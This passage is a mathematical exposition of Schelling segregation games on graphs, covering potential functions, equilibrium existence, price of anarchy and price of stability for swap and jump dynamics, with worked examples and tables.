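The first move multiplies the number of patterns by 5/16, which is the old share of 1/4 divided by the new share of 4/5. The same happens with every move. Suppose that an agent of type $t$ leaves group $x$ for group $y$. In the coefficient of group $x$, $n_x!$ becomes $(n_x-1)!$ and $n_x^t!$ becomes $(n_x^t-1)!$, while the factorials of the other types stay as they are. This multiplies the coefficient by $n_x^t/n_x$, the agent's old share. In group $y$ the coefficient grows by the factor $(n_y+1)/(n_y^t+1)$, which is 1 divided by the new share. So

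$$\text{change in } \Phi = \log(\text{old share}) - \log(\text{new share}).$$

Agents who seek their own type therefore lower Φ with every improving move, until no single move can lower it further. Bakers and millers, who want a smaller own-type share, raise it. For large groups, each term of Φ is roughly the group's size times the Shannon entropy of its types, a standard measure of how mixed they are, so a lower Φ means that the groups are less mixed overall.

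Because Φ lies between 0 and $n \log k$, and each improving move changes it by at least $1/(n^2+1)$, agents can make at most $n(n^2+1)\log k$ improving moves. For eight agents of two types, this bound is about 360, although the example took only two moves.

The result settled questions that more complicated proofs had left open. In *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations*, Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik (2025) let each baker choose only from certain locations. They proved that an equilibrium exists, using an elaborate algorithm, but did not know whether the game has a potential function. Restrictions only remove moves, so Φ is still a potential function when bakers or millers are restricted. It also covers agents with a tolerance threshold τ, because they move only when their share rises. On separate groups, their jumps therefore end for every τ, which is not true on all graphs.

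The basic utility excludes the agent itself, so Φ needs a small adjustment. The new potential replaces $n_g!$ with $(n_g-1)!$ in each group, makes the same change to the factorial for each type present, and ignores absent types. When an agent with an own-type companion moves to raise its utility, the factorials cancel as before and the new potential falls. An agent without such a companion has utility 0 and gains only by joining others of its type. That move lowers the number of types present, summed over all groups, by 1. No improving move raises this sum, so moves by agents without companions can happen only a limited number of times. The basic jump game on separate cliques therefore always reaches an equilibrium, whatever the sizes of the cliques.

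### Why the cancellation fails with overlap

When groups are separate, the mover and its new companions share one coalition, so the term that changes in Φ is the one the mover cares about. If coalitions overlap, however, each neighbour has a coalition of a different size and composition, and the mover considers only its own.

Suppose that a red agent sits at the centre of a star, with blue agents on ten of its leaves and an eleventh leaf empty. We attach one more node to one of the blue agents and put a second red agent there. Counting itself, that agent has an own-type share of 1/2. On the empty leaf, its only neighbour would be the red agent at the centre and its share would be 1, so it jumps. Its jump changes three coalitions:

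| Coalition of | Before | After | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent who jumps | 1 red, 1 blue | 2 red | 2 to 1 |
| The blue agent left behind | 2 red, 1 blue | 1 red, 1 blue | 3 to 2 |
| The red agent at the centre | 1 red, 10 blue | 2 red, 10 blue | 11 to 66 |

The product of the three numbers doubles from 66 to 132, so the sum of their logarithms rises by log 2. If the groups were separate, a rise in share from 1/2 to 1 would have lowered Φ by log 2. The large coalition around the centre has become more mixed, which outweighs the gain in purity elsewhere.

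The argument can't be extended to all graphs by choosing a different potential function, because with the basic utility, the cycle on the twelve-node graph rules out any potential. Agarwal and colleagues also constructed two-type jump games that have no equilibrium even when agents count themselves. Their construction uses stubborn agents, and in 2021 they left open whether an equilibrium always exists without such agents.

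### A utility that survives overlap

Agents may care about the numbers of friends and enemies next to them instead of the share. Call own-type neighbours friends and the others enemies, and let the utility be

$$u_i = \alpha f_i - \beta e_i, \qquad \alpha, \beta \ge 0.$$

Agarwal and colleagues proved that such a game has a potential function on every graph, whether agents move by jumping or swapping. The potential is the sum of all agents' utilities, including those of stubborn agents, which are calculated with the same formula.

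The proof relies on friendship and enmity being mutual. Suppose that α = β = 1 and an agent jumps from a node with one friend and two enemies to a node with two friends and one enemy, and that the two nodes share no neighbours. The agent's utility rises from −1 to 1. The friend it leaves loses 1, and the two enemies it leaves gain 1 each. At the new node, two friends gain 1 each and one enemy loses 1. The neighbours together gain 2, as much as the mover, so the sum of utilities rises by 4. In general, the sum rises by twice the mover's gain. When there are no stubborn agents, the sum is the social welfare. No improving move can start from the placement with the highest welfare, so that placement is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1.

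The idea comes from Bogomolnaia and Jackson, who used it to show that every symmetric additively separable hedonic game has a Nash stable partition. It doesn't require separate groups, only that an edge is worth the same to the agents at both ends. Shares don't meet this condition. If a leaf agent has a friend with three neighbours, the friend contributes 1 to the leaf agent's share, but the leaf agent contributes only 1/3 to the friend's. In a swap game on a regular graph, the two contributions are equal, so the number of same-type edges is a potential.

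On the ten-node tree, this difference determines whether the agents can settle. Let the root, all of branch 1 and the middle of branch 2 be red, and the other nodes blue. When agents care about shares, the red agent at the root swaps with a blue agent on a leaf of branch 2. With α = β = 1 instead, the red agent's utility is 2 − 1 = 1 at the root and would also be 1 on the leaf, so it stays. No other red agent can gain from a swap either, so the placement is an equilibrium.

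Mutual preferences also guarantee equilibria when agents care about more than their immediate neighbours. In the distance preservation games of Deligkas and colleagues, each agent wants to be at a particular distance from certain others, as guests at a banquet might. Some of these games have no jump equilibrium, even with only two agents on a path. But jump and swap equilibria always exist if every two agents agree on whether the distance between them matters and what it should be.

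### Friends who do not form types

In a social Schelling game, which Agarwal and colleagues also introduced, friendships between agents can form any network. The game has one graph of positions and another of friendships, and an agent's utility is the share of its neighbours who are its friends. Types are the special case in which the friendship network consists of separate cliques. In general, two friends of the same agent may not be friends with each other.

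This makes good placements harder to find. Suppose five guests sit at a round table with five chairs. They can all have utility 1 exactly when the friendship network contains a cycle through all five, because the seating order is then such a cycle. Deciding whether a network has a cycle through every node is NP-complete, so maximising welfare is NP-hard even on a ring. Finding an equilibrium on a ring is still easy, because the potential for paths and rings works for any friendships. The potential for linear utilities also works for any friendships.

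The entropy potential does need types, because it depends only on how many agents of each type are in a group. With general friendships and unlimited separate groups, everyone being together is always a trivial equilibrium, since an agent who left would be alone with utility 0. But the agents' moves need not lead to an equilibrium. Krogmann and colleagues cite a result of Bilò, Fanelli and others that, in fractional hedonic games, agents who always make their best move can keep moving forever, even when every two agents are either friends or worth nothing to each other.

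*Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* departs less from types by giving each agent a number, such as a runner's usual pace. Runners prefer training groups with numbers similar to their own. In one version, two runners are friends if their numbers differ by at most a fixed amount, so two friends of the same runner may not be friends with each other. Stable groupings exist in every version, for both jumps and swaps, even if the number of groups is limited. But jumps can cycle with only two groups if runners minimise the average difference and don't mind being alone.

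### Separating types from overlap

Keeping the graph but removing the types isolates the effect of overlap. Deligkas and colleagues do this in their network allocation games with anonymous preferences, where an agent's utility depends only on how many neighbouring nodes are occupied. Each agent can prefer a different number.

Swaps then always end, on every graph. When two agents trade places, the same nodes stay occupied, so nobody else's utility changes. The two traders gain, so the sum of utilities rises. Each agent's utility can take at most $n$ values and never falls, so there are fewer than $n^2$ swaps. In a Schelling game, a swap also leaves every other agent with the same number of neighbours, but it can change those neighbours' colours. The swaps on the ten-node tree can therefore go on forever only because the game has both types and overlap.

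When agents move by jumping, two agents on a path can be enough to prevent an equilibrium. Suppose the path has four nodes, and one agent wants a neighbour while the other wants none. If they are neighbours, the second agent can jump to a node that isn't next to the first. If they are not, the first agent can jump to a node next to the second.

Deligkas and colleagues compare their game with load balancing, in which jobs choose among separate machines, and think this separateness is the key reason equilibria exist there. The two agents on the path have no equilibrium because they want opposite things. They would also chase each other between two separate rooms, so the example is not good evidence that separateness is key. If all agents prefer more neighbours, or all prefer fewer, jumps end on every graph.

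A better test gives all agents the same preferences. Let $h(m)$ be the utility of being in a group of $m$ agents. With separate groups, compute $h(1) + h(2) + \dots + h(m)$ for each group of size $m$ and add these sums across groups. When an agent moves, the total changes by exactly the agent's gain, so it is a potential function for any $h$, and a stable placement always exists. On graphs with cycles, Deligkas and colleagues found games in which all agents have the same utility function and no placement is stable, even if agents may jump only to neighbouring nodes. Since separate groups would guarantee a stable placement, the instability in these games is due to the overlap between neighbourhoods alone.

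The table brings these results together. In its first row, all agents have the same utility function.

| What utility depends on | Separate groups | Overlapping neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours | Swaps and jumps always end | Swaps always end, but a jump equilibrium may not exist |
| Share of own type | Swaps and jumps always end | A swap or jump equilibrium may not exist |
| α · friends − β · enemies | Swaps and jumps always end | Swaps and jumps always end |

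### Joining without permission

Agents in a Schelling game end up together without the agreement that the word "coalition" suggests. They can't refuse a newcomer, expel a neighbour or stop a neighbour from leaving. When the red agent at the root of the ten-node tree trades places with a blue leaf agent, the utility of the red agent in the middle of branch 1 falls from 1 to 2/3. That middle agent has no say in the trade and can only look for a better place itself.

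Research on hedonic games has several notions of stability for different rules of admission. Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj (2018), in *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games*, compare three:

- A partition is Nash stable if no agent gains by moving alone to any group, whether or not the group's members like it.
- It is strong Nash stable if no set of agents can change groups at the same time so that all of them gain.
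- It is in the core if no set of agents would all gain by breaking away to form a new group. This suits settings in which joining an existing group requires permission.

In an example from Aziz and colleagues, six agents form two triangles of friends, and each agent also has one friend in the other triangle. In a fractional game, each agent has utility 3/6 when all six are together. Three agents who leave as a triangle get 2/3 each, so the group of six is not in the core. If utility is instead the number of friends in the group, each agent gets 3 in the group of six and 2 in a triangle, so they stay.

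Such groupings do not always exist. Aziz and colleagues constructed a fractional game with 40 agents whose core is empty, even though all friendships are mutual and equally valuable. Monaco and colleagues found that the core is never empty in modified fractional games, and proved that these games always have a strong Nash stable partition when friendships are mutual and equally valuable. If agents have types and there are enough groups for each type to have its own, a stable grouping always exists under either formula, because separating the types gives every agent the highest possible utility.

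Group moves can greatly affect welfare. In modified fractional games with equally valuable friendships, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of agents if they can move only one at a time, but is at most 2 if two agents can move together.

The standard equilibria of Schelling games, which consider only single jumps or paired swaps, allow for much less cooperation. Suppose a graph consists of a path of three nodes, occupied by R B R, and a separate pair of neighbouring empty nodes. All three agents have utility 0. Any agent who jumped to the empty pair would be alone there and still have utility 0, so the placement is a jump equilibrium. If the two red agents jumped together, each would have utility 1. No published study appears to examine which placements in Schelling games on graphs would be stable against joint jumps like this one, or against moves by larger groups.

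## Why can equilibria be inefficient, and how bad can the worst one be?

The two red agents in that example are stuck because neither can leave without the other. Welfare can also be low because a single agent in an important position has no reason to leave. For example, suppose eight red agents and two blue agents occupy a star with a centre and nine leaves, and can move only by swapping. Every placement on a star is then an equilibrium, so welfare depends on the colour of the agent that starts in the centre.

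| Agent in the centre | Utility in the centre | Utilities on the leaves | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1/9 | One blue agent with 1, eight red agents with 0 | 10/9 |
| Red | 7/9 | Seven red agents with 1, two blue agents with 0 | 70/9 |

Welfare would be seven times as high with a red agent in the centre. The blue agent there would have to swap places with a red agent on a leaf. Any red agent would agree, because its utility would rise from 0 to 7/9. The blue agent refuses, because its only neighbour would then be red and its utility would fall from 1/9 to 0. Its refusal leaves the other nine agents 61/9 worse off in total than they would be after the swap.

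### What a move does to the neighbours

In a Schelling game, an agent that moves can change the utility of all its old and new neighbours, but it considers only its own. Economists call such an ignored effect on others an externality. *Cities at Play* (2026) describes this disconnect between individual incentives and collective welfare as a central theme of research on Schelling's model and the models based on it.

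We can see how much an agent ignores by splitting welfare up by edges. In a swap game without stubborn agents, an edge between two agents of the same type adds $1/d_u$ to the utility of the agent at $u$ and $1/d_v$ to that of the agent at $v$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the numbers of neighbours. Therefore

$$\mathrm{SW} = \sum_{\text{same-type edges } uv} \left(\frac{1}{d_u} + \frac{1}{d_v}\right).$$

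On the star, every same-type edge is worth 1 to the agent on the leaf and 1/9 to the agent in the centre. A blue agent in the centre creates one such edge, for a total utility of 10/9, and a red agent creates seven, for a total of 70/9. The central agent's type affects the value of all nine edges, but the agent receives only a tenth of that value. An agent's own utility leaves out its effect on its neighbours, and this effect is largest when the agent has many neighbours who have few neighbours themselves.

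Because of externalities, agents can also leave a good placement by swapping positions. Suppose a hub is connected to eight leaves and a middle node, and the middle node's only other neighbour is an end node. One red agent is on a leaf, another is on the end node, and the other nine agents are blue. The blue agent on the hub and the red agent on the end node swap.

| Position | Before the swap | After the swap |
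|---|---|---|
| Hub | Blue agent with 8/9 | Red agent with 1/9 |
| End node | Red agent with 0 | Blue agent with 1 |
| Middle node | Blue agent with 1/2 | Blue agent with 1/2 |
| Seven leaves | Blue agents with 1 each | Blue agents with 0 each |
| Eighth leaf | Red agent with 0 | Red agent with 1 |
| Social welfare | 151/18 ≈ 8.4 | 47/18 ≈ 2.6 |

Each of the two agents who swap gains 1/9 in utility, but their swap lowers welfare by more than two-thirds. The new placement is an equilibrium, so the seven blue agents on the leaves have no profitable swap that would reverse this loss. On a regular graph, a profitable swap cannot lower welfare, because an edge between two agents of the same type adds equally to both agents' utilities.

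On the star, the placement with a blue agent in the centre is Pareto-optimal, even though its welfare is only a seventh of the maximum. This is because both blue agents have utility 0 whenever a red agent is in the centre.

### Exchanges that need two willing agents

Agents in a swap game can also be stuck in a placement that is worse for all of them than another one. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with three types and two agents of each. The graph is a triangle with one extra node attached to each corner. The corners hold a red, a blue and a green agent, and the nodes attached to them hold the other blue, green and red agents, respectively. Nobody has a neighbour of the same type, so welfare is 0.

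Each agent wants to be next to the only other agent of its type, but no agent that could make room would gain by doing so. By symmetry, we only need to check the two red agents.

- The red agent on the triangle would like the green agent's corner, which is next to the other red agent. The green agent would get the red agent's corner in return, where its neighbours would be two blue agents and a red one. It would still have utility 0, so it does not agree.
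- The red agent on the attached node would like any of the three nodes next to the other red agent. Two of them hold blue agents, who would get a single green neighbour in return. The third holds the green agent on the triangle, whose only neighbour would then be the red agent it had just traded with. None of them would gain.

If each pair instead occupied a corner and the node attached to it, the agents on the attached nodes would have utility 1 and those on the triangle 1/3, for a total welfare of 4. All six agents would be better off. The three agents on the attached nodes could reach this arrangement by rotating their positions, but the rules allow only swaps between two agents. Since the equilibrium has welfare 0, the price of anarchy is unbounded. The same construction, with a longer ring in place of the triangle, works for any larger number of types.

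This problem is much more limited with two types, because a red and a blue agent can disagree on whether to swap only if they are neighbours, as they are on the star. With a third type, a node that is bad for a red agent may be just as bad for a blue one.

### Why jump games have a welfare floor

Now suppose an extra empty node is attached to the red agent's corner of the triangle. The other red agent can jump there and get utility 1 without anyone's agreement. An empty node with occupied neighbours gives agents an outside option, and in an equilibrium no agent can have less utility than it would get by jumping there. Agarwal and colleagues used this to prove that every equilibrium of a jump game has welfare of at least 1 if the graph is connected, all agents are strategic and there are at least two agents of each type.

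Because the graph is connected and has an empty node, some empty node has at least one occupied neighbour. Let $x_j$ be the number of its neighbours of type $j$, let $s \ge 1$ be the total number of agents next to it, and let $n_j$ be the number of agents of type $j$ in the game. An agent of type $j$ who is not next to the empty node would get $x_j/s$ by jumping there. One who is already next to it would leave its old node empty, so it would get $(x_j-1)/(s-1)$, which we count as 0 if $s = 1$. In an equilibrium every agent has at least this much, so

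$$\mathrm{SW} \;\ge\; \sum_j \left[(n_j - x_j)\,\frac{x_j}{s} + x_j\,\frac{x_j-1}{s-1}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{s}\sum_j (n_j-1)\,x_j \;\ge\; 1.$$

The second inequality follows from replacing $s-1$ by $s$, which can only make the sum smaller, and adding the two terms for each type. The third holds because $n_j - 1$ is at least 1 and the $x_j$ add up to $s$.

For example, suppose there are five red and four blue agents, and the empty node is next to two red agents and one blue. By moving to the empty node, the three other red agents could get 2/3 each, the two red neighbours 1/2 each, the three other blue agents 1/3 each, and the blue neighbour 0. These add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4, so any equilibrium with this empty node has welfare of at least 4. The simplified expression in the middle gives 11/3.

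The last step also gives a stronger lower bound on welfare, the size of the smallest type minus 1, which matters when all types are large.

Both conditions are necessary. If the only blue agent sits in the centre of a star, with red agents on the leaves, everyone has utility 0 and nobody can gain by moving. If the graph is disconnected, a red and a blue agent may share the only edge while everyone else is on an isolated node. Welfare is again 0, and nobody can gain by moving because the empty nodes have no neighbours.

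### The bounds for connected graphs

The table gives the price of anarchy for games with a connected graph, at least two agents of each type and no stubborn agents. "Of order $n$" means the worst ratio grows in proportion to the number of agents.

| Game | Types of any size | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps, $k$ types | Of order $n$ | Between $2k-1$ and $2k$ |
| Swaps, two types | Of order $n$ | Between about 2.06 and 2.67 |
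| Swaps, three or more types | Unbounded | Unbounded |

For jumps, the ratio cannot exceed $n$, because welfare is at least 1 in an equilibrium and at most $n$ in any placement. Stars can come close to this limit. If we add an empty leaf to the ten-node star, both placements in the first table are jump equilibria, and the ratio of their welfare is still 7. In general, if every type but one has two agents, the ratio on such a star is at least $n - 2k + 1$.

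Balanced games avoid this because no type can be a tiny minority. If each type has $m$ agents, equilibrium welfare is at least $m-1$ and maximum welfare is at most $km$, so the ratio is at most $km/(m-1)$. This bound is $2k$ when $m = 2$ and smaller for larger $m$.

The example behind the lower bound of $2k-1$ shows a failure of coordination. There are two red and two blue agents, and the graph has a centre with four branches of one node and two branches of two nodes. A red agent is in the centre, and the other three agents are on short branches. The red agent in the centre has utility 1/3, the other red agent has 1, and the blue agents have 0. If each colour filled one of the long branches, all four agents would have utility 1. But a blue agent who moved to a long branch alone would still have utility 0, because it would be next to either the red agent in the centre or nobody. Welfare therefore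 stays at 4/3, a third of the maximum.

We can extend the example to larger groups by giving the graph $k$ long branches of $m$ nodes each and enough short branches for everyone. The ratio is then $(km-1)/(m-1)$, just below the upper bound. With two types, the worst ratio is between 3 and 4 for two agents per type, between 2.11 and 2.22 for ten, and between 2.01 and 2.02 for a hundred. For large balanced groups, the worst ratio is therefore close to $k$, the number of types. In the bad equilibrium, the type that holds the centre gets close to its maximum utility and the other types get none.

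### Why two-type swap games have a floor too

A swap game has no empty nodes to jump to, but with two types, an unhappy agent's node can serve the same purpose. Suppose a red agent has utility 0, so all its neighbours are blue. Any blue agent not next to it would get utility 1 by taking its place, and the red agent would agree to swap if it gained a red neighbour. In an equilibrium, such a blue agent must therefore already have utility 1. Agarwal and colleagues showed that at least one such blue agent always exists, and that welfare is at least 1 in every equilibrium. With a third type, the argument fails because the unhappy red agent may have green neighbours.

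Bilò and colleagues gave a sharper argument in *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games*. Let $a$ be the number of agents of the smaller type. We first pair as many of them as possible with agents of the larger type who are not their neighbours. In an equilibrium, the utilities in each pair must add up to at least 1, or the two agents would swap. If $x$ agents of the smaller type are left over, each must be a neighbour of every unpaired agent of the larger type. We then pair these $x$ agents with $x$ of those neighbours. All of these agents have at least $x$ neighbours, so the utilities in each of these pairs add up to at least $1 - 1/x$. The total over these $x$ pairs is therefore at least $x - 1$, so welfare is at least $a - 1$, the same lower bound as in jump games.

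The best placement must have at least one mixed edge, which keeps its welfare at or below $n - 1/a - 1/b$. This gives

$$\mathrm{PoA} \le \frac{n - \frac1a - \frac1b}{a-1}.$$

On the ten-node star, the bound is 9.375 and the actual ratio is 7. In a large population, the bound depends on the smaller type's share of the agents. If that share is a tenth, the best placement has at most about ten times the welfare of the worst equilibrium, however irregular the graph is.

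When the two types are equally large, the bound becomes $2(n+2)/n$. Agarwal and colleagues had proved an upper bound of 4 for balanced games. Bilò and colleagues lowered it to 3, the formula's value at $n = 4$, in the 2020 version of their paper. In the 2022 journal version, they showed that every equilibrium with four agents is optimal, so the bound is now at most 8/3, its value for six agents. It falls towards 2 as the number of agents grows.

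The best-known lower bound, 667/324 or about 2.06, comes from a game with nine agents of each colour. A hub has nine leaves, and its tenth neighbour belongs to a clique of eight nodes. Red agents occupy the hub and the clique, and blue agents occupy the leaves. The eight red agents in the clique have utility 1, the one on the hub has 1/10 and the blue agents have 0, for a total of 8.1. If the red agent on the hub swapped with a blue agent, welfare would rise to 16.675, but the red agent would lose its only red neighbour. The upper bound for 18 agents is 2.22, so no game of this size can be much worse. The ratio approaches 2 in larger versions, so in large balanced games the worst swap equilibrium has about half the maximum welfare.

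A Pareto-optimal placement can have far lower welfare than any swap equilibrium. Bullinger and colleagues proved that the best placement can have of order $n$ times the welfare of a Pareto-optimal one, even when the two types differ in size only by a constant factor. With such types, every swap equilibrium has at least a constant fraction of the maximum welfare.

### Stubborn agents

Stubborn agents can remove the floor, as on the four-node path where the placement R B R B has welfare 0. The same can happen with jumps. On a path of five nodes, let the agents at nodes 2 and 3 be a stubborn red and a stubborn blue agent. A strategic blue agent is at node 1, a strategic red agent is at node 4, and node 5 is empty:

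B R B R _

Both strategic agents have utility 0. At node 5, the blue agent's only neighbour would be the red agent at node 4, and the red agent would have no neighbours, so neither moves, although both would have utility 1 if they swapped places. The floor no longer holds because each type has only one strategic agent, so the agent who would need to jump to the empty node is the same neighbour who makes it attractive.

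Agarwal and colleagues therefore consider games in which every type has the same number of stubborn agents and the same number $t \ge 2$ of strategic agents. For jumps, equilibrium welfare is then at least $t - 1$, and the price of anarchy is again at most $2k$. Their worst example with stubborn agents reaches

$$2k \cdot \frac{3k-1}{3k+1},$$

which is about 2.86 for two types.

For swaps with two types, the price of anarchy is between 8/3 and 4 under the same conditions. The lower bound comes from a path of five nodes with an extra leaf attached to node 4. Node 2 holds a stubborn red agent and node 3 a stubborn blue one. Strategic red agents are at nodes 1 and 4, and strategic blue agents are at node 5 and on the extra leaf. Of the four strategic agents, only the red agent at node 1 has a neighbour of its own type, so welfare is 1. If the agents at nodes 4 and 5 traded places, welfare would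 rise to 8/3, because the blue agent now at node 4 would have utility 2/3 and the one on the extra leaf would have utility 1. But the red agent that moved to node 5 would still have utility 0, so it would not agree to the swap. With three or more types, the price of anarchy of swap games remains unbounded.

### Rings, grids and other special graphs

Bilò and colleagues also worked out how much the shape of the graph limits the damage in swap games with two types. On a ring with at least two agents of each type, everyone has a neighbour of the same type in an equilibrium. The worst case therefore consists of many short blocks. With six red and six blue agents it is

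R R B B R R B B R R B B

where every agent has utility 1/2 and welfare is 6. No red and blue agent want to swap, because their utilities add up to 1. Two blocks of six would give 10, so the ratio is 5/3. For larger balanced rings it approaches 2. On a path of twelve nodes, the two end agents in the same arrangement have utility 1, which raises welfare to 7. The maximum is 11, and the ratio is 11/7.

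The table gives results for other graphs and for the version in which only neighbours may swap. Every ordinary equilibrium is also an equilibrium when only neighbours may swap, so any upper bound for that version also holds for ordinary swaps.

| Graph | Ordinary swaps | Only neighbours may swap |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, with $2\alpha$ or $2\alpha+1$ neighbours per node | At most $2 + 1/\alpha$ | $2 + 1/\alpha$ |
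| Grid with four neighbours, at least two agents of each type | 2 | About 5/2 on large grids, 3 if the grid has only two rows |
| Grid with eight neighbours, at least two agents of each type | At most 4, and about 9/4 on large grids | At most 4, and about 9/4 on large grids |
| At most Δ neighbours per node, stars excluded | At most $2(\Delta^2+1)$ | Can reach about $\Delta(\Delta-1)/2$, at most $2(\Delta^2+1)$ |

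On a grid whose opposite sides are joined, the bound for regular graphs is 2.5 with four neighbours per node and 2.25 with eight. On the kind of map that Schelling used, selfish moves can therefore leave welfare a little below half of its maximum at worst, even if one colour is rare. Very large losses occur only when nodes have very different numbers of neighbours.

Bilò and colleagues list $2 + 1/\alpha$ as the exact value for ordinary swaps on regular graphs too, but the example that reaches it is stable only when swaps are restricted to neighbours. With three neighbours per node, the example is a ring of four-node groups. Within a group, all nodes are neighbours except one pair, and those two nodes connect the group to the groups on either side. Each group holds two red and two blue agents, and every agent shares a colour with one of its three neighbours. If two neighbours of different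 colours swapped, each would still have one neighbour of its own colour. But a red and a blue agent who are not neighbours would each go from 1/3 to 2/3 by swapping, so they would swap under the ordinary rules. If each group had a single colour, almost every agent could have utility 1, three times as much as in the example.

On irregular graphs, restricting swaps to neighbours can reduce welfare far more, even in balanced games. In one example, the centres of two stars are both joined to a connecting node. The first centre holds a red agent and has three leaves with blue agents. The second holds a blue agent and has four leaves with red agents. Another blue agent is on the connecting node. That agent has utility 1/2, the agent at the second centre has 1/5, and the other eight have 0. No two neighbours can both gain by trading places, so this assignment is an equilibrium with a welfare of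 0.7.

If agents could trade with anyone, the blue agents on the first star's leaves would swap places with red agents on the second star's leaves, and each agent's utility would rise from 0 to 1. One more swap, between the blue agent on the connecting node and the last red agent on the second star, would then raise welfare to 9.3, the highest possible. The restriction on trading guarantees that a stable placement exists on every tree, but it also makes the worst ratio in balanced games grow in proportion to the number of agents. Without the restriction, that ratio has an upper bound close to 2.

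### What the worst case says about typical outcomes

The price of anarchy measures how bad the worst equilibrium is on the worst graph, but not how often agents reach it. On the ten-node star, a blue agent starts in the centre in only a fifth of random placements. The average welfare is 58/9 by the formula of Bullinger and colleagues, and since nobody ever swaps on a star, this is also the average welfare of the equilibria that agents reach. The best placement has 1.21 times this average welfare and 7 times the welfare of the worst equilibrium.

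*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) refers to a measure of this kind, the average price of anarchy, which Sakos and colleagues introduced and which accounts for random starting points. For swaps on regular graphs, we can bound the average outcome without any simulation. Each swap raises welfare, so agents who start from a random placement end up, on average, with at least the welfare of a random placement. With 80 red and 20 blue agents, that is

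$$\frac{80 \cdot 79 + 20 \cdot 19}{99} \approx 67.7$$

out of at most 100. The bound that depends only on the sizes of the types would allow an equilibrium with a welfare of 19.

This reasoning does not carry over to irregular graphs. In the game with the hub and the middle node, random placements have an average welfare of 7.4. The agents started above this average, at 8.4, and one voluntary swap lowered their welfare to 2.6. Random starts therefore do not rule out bad equilibria on graphs where some nodes have many more neighbours than others.

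Simulations provide only indirect evidence. When all agents have equally many neighbours, welfare per agent is the average share of own-type neighbours, which researchers on segregation often report. This share ended at 81.5% in Schelling's experiment on a line, where people were content with half, and it might have been closer to the maximum if they had wanted more. *Schelling Games with Continuous Types* (2023), in which types are numbers instead of colours, reports simulations from random starts on 50-by-50 grids with opposite sides joined and eight neighbours per node. In the most segregated version, 99.79% of edges joined agents whose types differed by at most 1/2, and swaps led to more segregation than jumps. These results suggest that agents on regular grids usually get most of what they want, but none of them measures the welfare ratio of the basic game, and theory already predicts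 small losses on regular grids.

The price of anarchy also leaves out games without an equilibrium, but agents who never settle don't necessarily do badly. In the cycle of swaps on the ten-node tree, welfare alternates between 20/3 and 22/3, and 22/3 is the highest welfare of any placement on this tree. The agents keep reaching a best placement and then leaving it because two of them can do better by trading places.

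## Can even the best equilibrium be poor or segregated?

The ten-node tree has no equilibrium. Some other trees have equilibria, but all of them are worse than the best placement, which agents would leave, so the price of stability is above 1. Whether agents of different types are neighbors in the best equilibrium is a separate question.

### A swap tree with one mediocre equilibrium

Agarwal and colleagues constructed a tree whose root has $2x-1$ leaves and two branches, each with a middle node and $x$ leaves. There are $2x+1$ agents of each colour. For $x = 10$, the root has 19 leaves, each branch has 11 nodes, and 21 red and 21 blue agents fill the tree.

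Welfare would be highest if every leaf agent shared the colour of the agent next to it. This is impossible because the root and its leaves form a group of 20 nodes, each branch forms a group of 11, and no combination of these groups has exactly 21 nodes. The best placement therefore has one misplaced agent, a red one on a leaf of branch 1. The table shows how the agents move from this placement. It lists the colour of the root or middle node first, then the colours of its leaves.

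| Swaps so far | Root and its leaves | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R, 19 R | B, 9 B and 1 R | B, 10 B | 40.6 |
| 1 | R, 19 R | B, 10 B | R, 10 B | 31.0 |
| 2 | B, 19 R | B, 10 B | R, 9 B and 1 R | 12.1 |
| 11 | B, 9 B and 10 R | B, 10 B | R, 10 R | 31.4 |

The best placement is not an equilibrium, because the misplaced red agent and the blue agent in the middle of branch 2 both gain by swapping. The red agent's utility rises from 0 to 1/11, because the red agent at the root is now one of its eleven neighbours. The blue agent's utility rises from 10/11 to 1. The swap also reduces the utility of the ten blue agents on the leaves of branch 2 to 0.

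One of those ten then trades with the red agent at the root, who goes from 20/21 to 1 while the blue agent goes from 0 to 1/21. The 19 red agents on the root's leaves lose their only red neighbour. Nine of them recover by trading places with the nine blue agents left on branch 2, which raises both agents in each pair from 0 to 1. The last row is an equilibrium, but the agents may not reach it. After the second swap, the agents at the root and in the middle of branch 2 could also trade, which restores a best placement and lets the cycle begin again.

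Up to symmetry, this is the only equilibrium. Let the root be red:

- If a blue agent is on one of the root's leaves, it has utility 0 and would trade with any red agent in the branches who has a blue neighbour. Each branch must therefore have a single colour. Two branches of the same colour would need 22 agents, so one is red and the other blue.
- If only red agents are on the root's leaves, one red agent is left over for the branches. It is either on a leaf, as in the first row, or in the middle, as in the second, and neither placement is stable.

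The best placement has 1.29 times the welfare of the equilibrium. For larger $x$, the best placement has welfare close to $4x$ and the equilibrium close to $3x$, because $x$ leaf agents in the equilibrium have a root of a different colour. The ratio therefore tends to 4/3. The price of stability cannot exceed the price of anarchy, so in large balanced swap games with two types it lies between 4/3 and about 2. With three or more types, the price of anarchy is unbounded, so it gives no upper bound on the price of stability.

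### Jumps can cost half the welfare

For jump games, Agarwal and colleagues used a tree of eleven nodes with five red and five blue agents. The root has three neighbours, two with three leaves each and one with a single leaf. In the only equilibrium, four red agents fill one of the three-leaf neighbours and its leaves, and four blue agents fill the other. The fifth red agent is at the root, and the fifth blue agent is on the single leaf, whose only neighbour is empty. The welfare of this equilibrium is 33/4.

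They compared this with an unstable placement whose welfare is 34/4, so the price of stability is at least 34/33. Another placement on the same tree has a slightly higher welfare of 26/3, about 5% above the equilibrium. In it, the root is empty, four blue agents fill one group, two red agents fill the pair, and the other three red agents share the remaining group with a blue agent on a leaf.

A loss of 3% or 5% might suggest that the best equilibrium is usually good enough. Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris (2021), in *Not all Strangers are the Same*, proved otherwise by raising the bound to almost 2. One of the smaller games in their family has 4,620 agents of each colour and a single empty node. Its graph has these parts:

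- **The clique** has 2,205 nodes, each with a leaf of its own.
- **The connecting nodes** number 210, in 21 groups of ten. Each is a neighbour of every clique node.
- **The outer nodes** number 4,410, in 21 groups of 210. Each is a neighbour of the ten connecting nodes in the matching group.
- **The hub** is a neighbour of all the outer nodes and has 210 leaves.

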